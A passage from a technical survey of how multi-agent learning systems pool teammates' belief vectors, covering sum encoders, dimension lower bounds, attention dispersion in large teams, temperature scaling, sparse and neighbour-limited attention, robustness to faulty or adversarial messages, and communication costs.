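A simpler remedy is to replace the average with a sum, as Deep Sets does. The exact rule for independent evidence is a sum of log-odds. A softmax module can also output its denominator, $Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$, along with the average, and multiplying the two gives the unnormalised sum. In the worked example with three robots, doubling the team raises $Z$ from 6.437 to 12.874, while the average stays at (0.845, 0.578).

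Another option is to give later layers the team size $N$ as a separate input, much as Lahoud and Khawam append the fraction of reports that arrived. Multiplying the average by $N$ gives the sum when the weights are equal, but when they are unequal, $N$ also counts agents that attention has ignored. For example, $N$ is 10 for a team of ten robots whether two or five of them have seen the landmark. The input is also useless if team size never varies during training.

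A learned vector that is always in the set also provides a rough count. If this vector and all $N$ agents have a score of 0, the agents' total weight is $N/(N+1)$, which is 0.5 for one agent and 0.667 for two. But it is 0.990 for 100 agents and 0.995 for 200, so the signal is weak for large teams.

When a team is larger than any in training, a sum gives the later layers larger numbers than they received in training. Zhang considers this a serious obstacle to counting, since networks are sensitive to the scale of their inputs. Errors also accumulate in a sum. If the network overstates each robot's log-odds by 0.1, it inflates the fused odds by a factor of 1.35 for three robots and 20 for thirty. In an average, the error would stay at 0.1. A sum also counts repeated evidence each time it appears, so it is a better choice for teams whose members mostly gather their own evidence.

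### A sum encoder for received messages

Hu and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a sum for agents that communicate over an unreliable radio channel. The number of messages that reach an agent changes from step to step. The agent passes each message $m_j$ through a shared network and adds up the results:

$$\Phi(c) = \sum_{m_j \in c} \text{MLP}(m_j),$$

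where $c$ is the collection of messages it received. They prove that if there are finitely many possible messages, some setting of the weights makes $\Phi$ injective, meaning that different collections always give different sums. Messages on a computer have finite precision, so the condition holds.

The proof gives each possible message a code with its own entry, like those for "free", "taken" and "unknown" in the Deep Sets example, so the sum is a list of how often each message occurs, written $n(c)$. Unlike in attention pooling, one and two copies of a message give different results.

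A real network will only approximate these codes. If its error on any single message is at most $\varepsilon$, and an agent receives at most $N-1$ messages, then

$$\lVert n(c) - n(c') \rVert \le \lVert \Phi(c) - \Phi(c') \rVert + 2(N-1)\,\varepsilon.$$

Two different lists of counts are at least 1 apart. If two collections had the same sum, their lists could be at most $2(N-1)\varepsilon$ apart, so different collections must have different sums when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2(N-1))$. This limit is 0.25 for three agents and 0.056 for ten, so larger teams need more accurate codes.

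The construction is impractical for rich messages because it needs one entry per possible message. There are 65,536 possible messages made of 16 yes-or-no entries, and 2¹²⁸ made of 128. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

The sum encoder scored best in two tasks, with five training runs per method. In a task with obstacles, predators took 18.7 steps on average to catch their prey with the sum encoder, 21.2 with an average and 24.0 with a list in fixed order. In a task where agents fell trees, the sum scored 22.6, the average 38.2 and the fixed-order list 29.0, where lower is better. Averaging may have done so badly there because each tree needs at least two agents beside it, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

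These comparisons use a plain average. The nearest comparison for attention is with TarMAC, which uses it to combine messages. On a 10×10 grid with four predators, agents took 43.0 steps with TarMAC and 21.4 with the sum encoder and the same type of mixing network. Agents without messages took 25.0. Hu and Krishnamachari had to adapt TarMAC from a different training method, so the loss of counts may explain little of the gap.

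### How many numbers a summary needs

A sum preserves the count, but a summed vector of fixed length can still be too short to hold the rest of the information. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) shows that if each of $N$ agents contributes one real number, the summed vector in Deep Sets needs at least $N$ entries for the model to represent every continuous order-invariant function. This result assumes that both networks in Deep Sets are continuous, as ordinary neural networks are.

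If continuity is not required, a single entry can be enough in theory. Zaheer and colleagues' original proof for countable collections stores a set in one number by giving each possible element its own digit in base 4. With 100 possible messages, the last one changes the number by only 4⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is far below the precision of normal computer arithmetic.

*Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021), the longer version of the work, proves the lower bound using the maximum. Suppose the network returns the largest number in a set exactly, for teams of up to $N$ agents. If two sets of the same size have the same summary, their largest elements must be equal. Subtracting that element's contribution from both sums leaves equal summaries for the remaining elements, so the next largest must also be equal. Repeating this step shows that the two sets are identical.

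The summary is therefore a continuous map that sends different sorted lists of $N$ numbers to different points. A theorem of topology rules out such a map from $N$ dimensions into fewer, just as no continuous map can flatten a square onto a line without making some points coincide.

For three robots at distances 3, 2 and 1, the sum of the distances is 6 and the sum of their squares is 14. The distances 3.155, 1.423 and 1.423 give the same two totals but have a different maximum. The sum of cubes distinguishes the two sets, since it is 36 for the first and about 37.2 for the second. In general, the first $N$ sums of powers determine a set of $N$ numbers, so $N$ entries are also sufficient.

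Approximation can be much easier. The formula $\frac{1}{a}\ln\sum_i e^{a x_i}$ needs only one summed entry and exceeds the true maximum by at most $(\ln N)/a$, which is 0.023 for ten agents and $a = 100$. But Wagstaff and colleagues found another simple function that is hard to approximate. It takes three numbers between −1 and 1 and returns the largest minus the middle plus the smallest. Any network with only two summed entries will be wrong by at least 1 on some input, so its worst-case error is no better than that of always answering 0.

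The sum must be larger when beliefs are vectors. *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (Sved, Nambiar and Siegel, 2026) proves that if each of $N$ agents contributes $d$ numbers, the sum needs at least $d(N-1)$ entries. Dym and Gortler had already shown that $2Nd+1$ are enough. For 16 agents with 128 entries each, the minimum is therefore between 1,920 and 4,097. Attention pooling applied directly to the belief vectors is hardly better. Its output is a list of sums divided by one more sum, $Z$, so a summary with $D$ entries contains no more information than a sum with $D+1$.

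Many useful summaries can be far shorter, because the bound covers every possible function and most tasks need only a few functions. Fusing independent evidence about one yes-or-no fact requires only one summed entry, whatever the team's size. The agents' beliefs may also overlap, so the team's vectors vary in far fewer than $Nd$ independent ways. The bound also concerns the largest error, which may occur in situations the team rarely meets. However, Wagstaff and colleagues warn that a network with just enough entries may be hard to train, so extra width can help even where it is not theoretically necessary.

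### Can repeated attention avoid the limit?

Zhao and colleagues use the 2019–2021 bound to argue that their consensus network, CMAT, needs more than mean pooling. Their proposition concerns summaries of the form

$$c = \psi\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\hat o^i)\Big),$$

where $\hat o^i$ is the encoder's output for agent $i$. If two teams have the same average of $\phi$, they get the same $c$, so the network cannot represent a consensus that should differ between them. With $\phi(x) = x$, for example, robots at distances 1 and 3 give the same average as two robots at distance 2.

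The proof is correct for teams that share an average, but it does not support the proposition's broader claim that mean pooling is limited to first-order statistics at any fixed width. Mean pooling gives first-order statistics of $\phi(x)$, which can include higher-order statistics of $x$. With $\phi(x) = (x, x^2)$, for example, the two teams have averages of (2, 5) and (2, 4), which $\psi$ can distinguish. For a fixed team size, an average with enough entries preserves as much information as a sum.

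Zhao and colleagues also state that repeated attention avoids the need for a summary that grows with the team. Attention does help if the network needs one particular quantity, because the network can compare agents while each still has its own row, compute the answer, and pass only that answer through the summary. At the extreme, a network that processes all $N$ agents together before pooling can compute the team's value directly, and the summary needs only one entry to carry it.

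For networks that process agents in pairs before adding up the results, Sved and colleagues proved a weaker lower bound, which grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d(N-2)}$, up to a constant. In the example with 16 agents, their formula gives a minimum of 22 entries, compared with 1,920 for Deep Sets. The true requirement for pairwise networks could be anywhere from 22 to 4,097. Self-attention resembles this pairwise design, but it normalises its weights and usually has several layers.

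The advantage disappears if the summary must support any function that later layers might compute, as when a frozen encoder is used for many tasks. Sved and colleagues show that a fixed encoder in this case needs at least $Nd$ entries, however many agents it compares at once. The reason is again topological, so it applies to any continuous encoder, including one with self-attention. The set autoencoder of Kortvelesy and colleagues is consistent with this result, since it was almost perfect with $Nd$ entries and much less accurate with half as many.

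CMAT's repeated steps do not avoid the limit either, because they cannot recover information lost in the first pooling step. The action networks can get some of it from the agents' own encoder outputs, which self-attention has already combined with data from the rest of the team. The critic has only the first pooled vector, so it gives a team the same value as a team with every agent duplicated.

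### Faulty and hostile agents

A high attention score does not mean that an agent is probably right, because training adjusts the scores only to lower the loss, usually on data in which every agent works properly. The score also depends on the vector that the agent sends, so a broken or hostile agent can affect both the content it contributes and the weight that content receives.

In a team of ten, if nine agents have equal scores and the tenth scores $g$ higher, the tenth agent's weight is $e^g/(e^g + 9)$. A lead of 2.2 gives it half the total weight, and a lead of 5 gives it 94%. Self-attention layers can also spread a false report into the other agents' vectors before pooling.

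Adding log-odds is also unsafe, because it treats every reported confidence as justified. Suppose nine robots independently reach a belief of 0.2 that a landmark is free, from a prior of 0.5, and a tenth falsely reports 0.999999. The nine contribute −12.5 in total and the tenth contributes +13.8, so the fused belief is 0.79. Limiting each contribution to between −3 and 3 would reduce the fused belief to below 0.0001, but it would also weaken the contribution of a robot that is standing on the landmark and has good reason to be certain.

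Recent experiments show that false messages are a practical problem for learned communication in general. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) describes attacks that alter only the messages one agent receives. The attacker knows the victim's network and uses the gradients of the messages to choose which agent to target and when. In attention pooling, the gradient of the summary with respect to an agent's value is that agent's weight, so the message with the largest weight is an obvious target.

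*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) tests two existing communication methods against random messages and against an attacker that has learned to minimise the victim's reward. It defends against such attacks by including them in training. Other defences try to detect and repair malicious messages, or act on different subsets of the messages received. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) notes that these defences typically add communication stages, so training and operation take more resources.

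A separate network can also check messages before fusion. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) tests this with six agents in a simulated battle where 90% of messages are lost. The attacks either manipulate messages on the links between agents or hijack one to six of the agents. Replaying old messages did the least harm, because the messages were genuine, though out of date. The checking network restored the team's performance, even though its training had not included hijacked agents. However, each kind of manipulation had its own checker, an advantage that a team facing an unknown attack would not have.

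An attention mask can completely remove a message once a checker rejects it, but deciding which messages to reject is harder. If only one predator has found the prey, its message will differ from all the others, and a checker that looks for disagreement could discard the team's most useful report.

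## What happens to attention as the team grows

A single useful report can also get lost when every agent is honest, because the softmax gives every agent some weight, and in a large team many small weights add up. If one agent scores 5 higher than the others, whose scores are all equal, it gets 94% of the weight in a team of ten, as in the previous section, but only 60% among 100 agents and 13% among 1,000. This spreading of attention over more agents is called dispersion.

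### Why the weights must shrink

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that dispersion is unavoidable if the scores stay within a fixed range. Suppose every score lies between $m$ and $M$, and let $\delta = M - m$. The weight of agent $j$ is $e^{s_j}$ divided by the sum of all $N$ exponentials. The numerator is at most $e^M$, and each term in the sum is at least $e^m$, so the weight is at most $e^\delta/N$. Exchanging the two limits gives a lower bound in the same way:

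$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{N} \;\le\; \alpha_j \;\le\; \frac{e^{\delta}}{N}.$$

Both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/N$, so no agent can keep a fixed share of the weight as the team grows.

A trained transformer has such a fixed range if its inputs are bounded. Its layers are continuous, so bounded inputs lead to bounded outputs, and a weighted average can't leave the range of the values it averages. Veličković and colleagues prove this for inputs from a finite list of possible vectors. *SEMA* (Tran, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to all bounded inputs, including belief vectors with entries between −1 and 1. It also covers any attention that applies a continuous, positive function to each score and divides by the total. Adding layers or heads therefore does not prevent dispersion.

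The upper bound is uninformative for small teams because it exceeds 1. With $\delta = 10$, it stays above 1 until the team has about 22,000 members. Real networks often have a smaller range. When Veličković and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2B about 4,000 tokens of program code, the range of scores averaged 5.69 across its attention heads. An agent whose score is 5.69 higher than each of the others' gets less than half the attention weight once the team has about 300 members.

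To hold 90% of the weight against $N-1$ equal competitors, an agent needs a lead of

$$g = \ln\big(9(N-1)\big),$$

which is 4.4 for ten agents, 6.8 for 100 and 9.1 for 1,000. A network that trains on teams of 1,000 can learn a lead of 9.1. A network that trains on teams of ten has little reason to, because the training signal for a larger lead nearly vanishes once the weight is close to 1. The main danger is therefore in using a network on much larger teams than it trained on.

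### Which tasks suffer

Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its output depends on a constant number of inputs, however many it receives. Finding the one robot that saw the target is a sharp task. Dispersion does no harm in estimating the team's average battery level, which isn't a sharp task, because an average weights all inputs equally.

A task is also safe if the number of relevant agents grows in proportion to the team. If 100 robots out of 1,000 saw the target, and each has a lead of 5, together they get 94% of the attention weight, the same share as one such robot in a team of ten.

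Even in a sharp task, dispersion weakens the signal but doesn't necessarily destroy it. Suppose the robot that saw the target has value 1, and the other 999 have independent values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If that robot's attention score leads the others by 5, it contributes 0.129 to the summary, which is 4.7 times the standard deviation of the other robots' combined contribution. A later layer could detect that, but if it was trained on teams of ten, it was fitted to a contribution of about 0.94.

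Dispersion may have contributed to two results from earlier sections. The more plausible case is the Set Transformer, whose attention pooling fell behind maximum pooling on objects made of 5,000 points. One point among 5,000 needs a lead of 10.7 to hold 90% of the weight, whereas a maximum ignores smaller values however many there are. Dispersion is probably not the main reason UPDeT did much worse in StarCraft battles of 20 against 20, because UPDeT trained at that size and a lead of 5 among 40 units still gives 79% of the weight.

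### Finding the largest item in a set

Veličković and colleagues measured dispersion on a task called maximum retrieval. Each item in a set has a priority and one of ten classes, and the task is to predict the class of the highest-priority item. They trained a network with one attention head on sets of up to 16 items, then tested it on larger ones. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten training runs. Guessing would score about 10%. The last column is for a modified softmax, described below.

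| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| 64 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 256 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| 1,024 | 53.8 | 57.7 |
| 4,096 | 22.6 | 24.9 |
| 16,384 | 12.4 | 14.0 |

In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) argues that dispersion is only one of three ways soft attention fails on large inputs. The argument depends on the softmax's temperature $\theta$, which divides every score before the exponential. Lowering the temperature concentrates the weight on the highest scores, and at zero temperature only the highest-scoring item gets any weight.

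To isolate dispersion, Mohsenvand hand-set the weights of a network that determines whether two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand in the card game SET. A temperature tuned for 8 cards on the table failed at 48 cards and above, and one tuned for 32 cards failed at 256 and above. A temperature that fell with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

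Attention also loses resolution as a set grows. The best scores get closer together, until errors too small to matter in training determine the outcome. In Mohsenvand's own softmax networks for maximum retrieval, each class had a small constant score error, equivalent to a few thousandths of the priority range. The average gap between neighbouring priorities is about 0.06 for 16 items, so these errors rarely mattered in training. For 4,096 items the gap is about 0.0002, and the networks often ranked items by class instead of priority. Setting the temperature to zero raised accuracy at that size only from 17.6% to 36.3%, because it cannot correct a wrong ranking. These networks were less accurate than the published ones, by up to 18.5 percentage points, so they are better evidence of the cause than of the usual accuracy.

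The remaining failure, carried error, affects networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. In a graph-search task, one such network's margin in favour of the right answer was about 15 at depths like those in training, but fell to between −0.6 and 4.4 deeper in the search (a negative margin means a wrong answer). CMAT also refines a vector repeatedly, normally once per agent, so errors could build up over more steps in a larger team, though its experiments did not test this.

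Mohsenvand's solution for maximum retrieval compares the items' priorities directly, counts how many other items outrank each one, and picks the item with a count of zero. The training sets had no more than 16 items, yet accuracy stayed at or above 99.95% in all ten training runs, even with 16,384 items. A version trained with a soft count fell to 42% accuracy at 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand switched that network to exact counts without retraining it, its accuracy rose to at least 99.96% at all sizes, which shows that it had learned the right comparisons and that the soft count had caused the errors.

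The general form of the layer keeps a vector for every pair of items and processes each pair through each of the other items, so each pass takes work proportional to $N^3$. For 1,000 agents, that is a billion steps in each of the layer's many channels. Maximum retrieval needs only pairwise comparisons.

### What these tests leave open for teams

Neither Veličković and colleagues nor Mohsenvand tested teams of agents. Their items have exact numerical priorities, and Mohsenvand's network receives the result of every pairwise comparison. Belief vectors have no such priorities, so a fusion module has to learn which report matters, and this can change with the situation. If it ranks the reports wrongly, exact selection will give all the weight to the wrong robot's report.

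The sizes also differ greatly. Most of the benchmark teams in earlier sections had 3 to 30 members, and the softmax network in the table lost only about four points between 16 and 64 items. Dispersion may therefore be a minor problem for small teams but a serious one for swarms. To predict the team size at which it becomes serious, researchers would need to measure the range of scores in a trained fusion module, then test the module in larger teams on a task where only one agent has the crucial observation. Agents can also look again or move closer, so a blurred summary at one time step need not ruin the outcome.

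### Adjusting the temperature

One remedy is to multiply all scores by $c \ln N$, which lowers the temperature as the team grows. A lead of $g$ then becomes $cg \ln N$, and the leading agent's weight is

$$\frac{N^{cg}}{N^{cg} + N - 1}.$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches 1 if $cg$ is greater than 1 and 0 if it is smaller, so the rule works only for leads that are large enough. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds the same threshold in a model of self-attention where the gaps between the best scores stay roughly constant. Attention pulls the vectors together below the threshold and leaves them unchanged above it, so above it the agents would learn nothing from one another.

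Other assumptions give different rates. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) compares rules that multiply the scores by different powers of $\ln N$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the appropriate factor grows only as $\sqrt{\ln N}$, because the gap between the highest scores and the rest already widens as the set grows. In the paper's experiments, the factor that networks learned grew more slowly than $\ln N$ on both datasets.

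Suppose a network trained on ten agents scores the relevant agent 5 above each of the others, which gives it 94% of the softmax weight. If the team grows to 1,000 and the lead stays at 5, that agent's weight falls to 13%. Multiplying the scores by $\ln 1000/\ln 10 = 3$, as the language model Qwen does for inputs longer than its training window, raises the weight to 99.97%, while multiplying them by $\sqrt{3}$ raises it to 85%. The factor of 3 overshoots the original 94%, and it enlarges mistaken leads as much as correct ones.

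Veličković and colleagues instead adapt the temperature to how spread out the weights are. Their fitted formula lowers the temperature when the weights are too even and never raises it above its normal value. This requires no retraining, but the largest gain in their table is 3.9 percentage points. They call the method ad hoc and acknowledge that dispersion still occurs in sufficiently large sets. The method improved Gemma 2B on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks when they also used it during fine-tuning.

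Sharpening attention too much can hurt performance in teams of agents. *STAIRS-Former* (2026) tried temperatures of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 in a transformer for StarCraft teams, and performance fell when the temperature was too low. The attention maps showed that this was because the network attended almost only to its summary of the past at every time step. The experiment didn't adjust the temperature to team size, so it doesn't test the logarithmic rules.

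### Sparse and hard selection

Sparse attention can give an irrelevant agent a weight of exactly zero, which the softmax never does. A simple version, sparsemax, computes

$$\alpha_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\, 0),$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. An agent that leads all others by at least 1 gets all the weight, in a team of any size. An agent with a lead of 0.5 over equal competitors always keeps slightly more than half. Tran and colleagues' theorem does not apply because it assumes that every agent has a positive weight.

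Sparsemax still works well only when the relevant agent stands out. In maximum retrieval, the gap between the largest item and the runner-up shrinks as the set grows, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports 44.6% accuracy with sparsemax on its largest sets. A sparser setting in the same family of methods did worse, at 28.1%. Adding a learned scaling of the scores gave 44.5% to 55.1%, depending on its settings. Mohsenvand cites 62.7% at 4,096 items as the paper's best result, which is well above softmax's 22.6% but far from solving the task.

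Top-$k$ attention keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring agents. This limits dispersion because the number of competitors no longer grows with the team, but the designer has to choose $k$ in advance. With $k = 3$, the module loses seven reports if ten robots have each seen a different target, and includes two irrelevant ones if only one robot has seen anything. Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) raise this objection for language models in *DashAttention*, and add that the abrupt cutoff prevents training from directly learning which items to select. Their alternative uses sparse attention to choose a variable number of text blocks. It matched the accuracy of full attention at 75% sparsity, but they did not test it on agents.

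Selecting only the highest-scoring agent removes dispersion completely, but Veličković and colleagues note that large transformers tend to train poorly with hard selection, and that applying it after training can lower accuracy when the wrong item has the top score. Mohsenvand avoids the training problem by using hard decisions to compute the output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradients. The layer also keeps the number of items tied for the best score, so one agent and two identical agents give different results, which is impossible with a softmax average. But real belief vectors rarely tie exactly, and a faulty agent with the highest score would determine the whole result.

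### Attending only to nearby robots

In robot teams, distance can limit how many robots compete for each robot's attention without ranking them first. If each robot attends only to others within a fixed radius, and crowding does not increase, its number of neighbours stays about the same as the team grows. Tran and colleagues show that attention over a fixed number of items does not disperse, but point out that it no longer covers all the items.

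*MAST* (Owerko, Vatnsdal and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for simulated robots that have to spread out over an equal number of goals. Each robot observes only its three nearest teammates and three nearest goals, and receives belief vectors from others over a radio network. The attention scores depend on the robots' relative physical positions rather than their order in a list, so the network remains equivariant.

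The network learned to imitate a central planner with 100 robots in a square kilometre and was tested with up to 1,000. Limiting each robot's attention to others within 250 metres gave the best compromise between success with 100 robots and transfer to larger teams. At the training density, a circle of that radius contains about 20 robots. In another task, covering areas of varying importance with sensors, the network was trained with 32 robots and tested with up to 128 at the same density. It beat a graph neural network in the smallest area but only matched it in the largest, and it fell further behind an expert with full information as the area grew.

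Owerko and colleagues attribute the benefit of limiting attention mainly to its effect on the position codes, which can confuse distant locations in an area larger than the training one. These results do not show that the limit helped by preventing dispersion. With a different position code, one version of the network transferred about equally well with a 250-metre limit and with no limit, which would be surprising if dispersion were the main problem. The researchers also trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller effects.

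The formula printed in *MAST* removes distant robots from the weighted sum but leaves their exponentials in the denominator. Implemented literally, it would shrink the output as more distant robots joined, so the softmax should run over the neighbours only.

The formula in COMPASS, a later system from the same group, does this. In *Controlling Collectives of AI Agents in Reasoning Space with Spatial Transformers*, Vatnsdal, Gopal and colleagues (2026) give each simulated robot a small language model that interprets a command such as "go east". A spatial transformer then combines the robots' interpretations and movements. Each robot attends to teammates within 4 metres, about a dozen at the training density, and four layers let information travel across up to four robot-to-robot links in one pass.

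COMPASS was trained on flocks of 32 and 64 robots and tested on flocks of 8 to 1,024. The heading error fell from 2.79° with 8 robots to 0.34° with 1,024, which the COMPASS paper attributes to the consensus of many different interpretations. However, the error was measured on the heading of the flock's centre of mass, where individual errors partly cancel. If the individual errors were independent, averaging alone would reduce the heading error by a factor of about 11 between these two sizes, more than the observed factor of about 8.

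Flocking is also a task that dispersion should not harm. Every robot receives the command and all of them should fly the same way, so an average of their interpretations is close to what the team needs. A harder test would give the command to only one robot out of 1,024. Likewise, Owerko and colleagues suggest that information from distant robots probably matters little in their navigation task. Both systems show that local attention can work in teams about ten to sixteen times larger than those in training, but they do not show that it can deliver one crucial report from a distant robot.

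*Discrete Diffusion for Complex and Congested Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026) uses a similar neighbour-based attention to plan collision-free routes, and also reports that its method remains effective on teams much larger than those in training.

### Computation

The table lists the number of attention scores that one layer computes per head, for the designs in this and earlier sections. The column for neighbours assumes that each robot has at most 20 neighbours, including itself.

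| Team size | One pooling query | 16 inducing points | Neighbours only | Full self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 320 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 3,200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

Sparse attention doesn't automatically reduce these numbers. To find the $k$ highest-scoring agents, a program must first compute all the scores. DashAttention saves work by scoring summaries of text blocks first, and a robot team could do the same with groups of nearby robots.

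A million scores is manageable for a central critic. But if each of 1,000 robots has to run the whole network on everyone's belief vectors, together they compute a billion scores per layer. In COMPASS, each robot avoids this repeated work by computing only its own row of attention weights, but it has to exchange new vectors with its neighbours after every layer.

Inducing points are learned vectors through which a set encoder can pass its information. In a large team, they avoid most of the computation of full self-attention, but they do not prevent dispersion. Each inducing point takes a softmax average over the whole team, so one agent out of 1,000 still needs a score lead of 9.1 to receive most of its weight. Everything the agents learn from one another in that layer must also fit into the same 16 vectors. If 50 robots report unrelated facts, some vectors must hold several facts, and the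 layer may lose details that direct comparison between the robots would have kept.

### Communication

If every agent sends its belief vector to every other, each receives $N-1$ messages and the team has $N(N-1)$ deliveries per time step, as *s³* (2026) points out for teams of language models. That is 90 deliveries for ten agents and 999,000 for 1,000. If each belief vector has 128 four-byte numbers, the larger team receives about 511 megabytes per time step in total. Limiting each agent to 20 neighbours reduces this to about 10 megabytes. A radio broadcast can reach many agents at once, so the number of transmissions grows only in proportion to $N$, but every agent still has to receive and process the messages.

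For language models, messages also take up input space, while the allowance for each agent stays fixed. Vatnsdal and colleagues tested a version of their system that wrote the neighbours' positions and velocities into each robot's prompt. A flock of 64 broke into 15 groups and flew at half the commanded speed, which was worse than with no communication. Most of the models' reasoning was about the neighbours, and little was about which direction to fly.

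Messages that travel through several robots also arrive late. In the MAST experiments, delays of up to one second per relay barely affected a network trained with attention only between robots connected by radio. The success rate of a network trained without this restriction fell from about 90% under central control to just over 80% with the longest delay.

Attention pooling with a fixed query can use less communication because its numerator and denominator are both sums. Robots can pass partial sums along a tree, each adding its own contribution before sending the result on. For 1,000 robots, collecting the sums takes 999 messages and sending the summary back takes another 999, and the result is exactly the same as if one computer had received every belief vector. The first step of an induced attention block can work this way too, with one pair of sums per inducing point. Full self-attention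 can't share the sums like this because each agent has its own query. The tree also makes the summary less reliable, because if a robot partway up fails, the reports from all the robots below it are lost.
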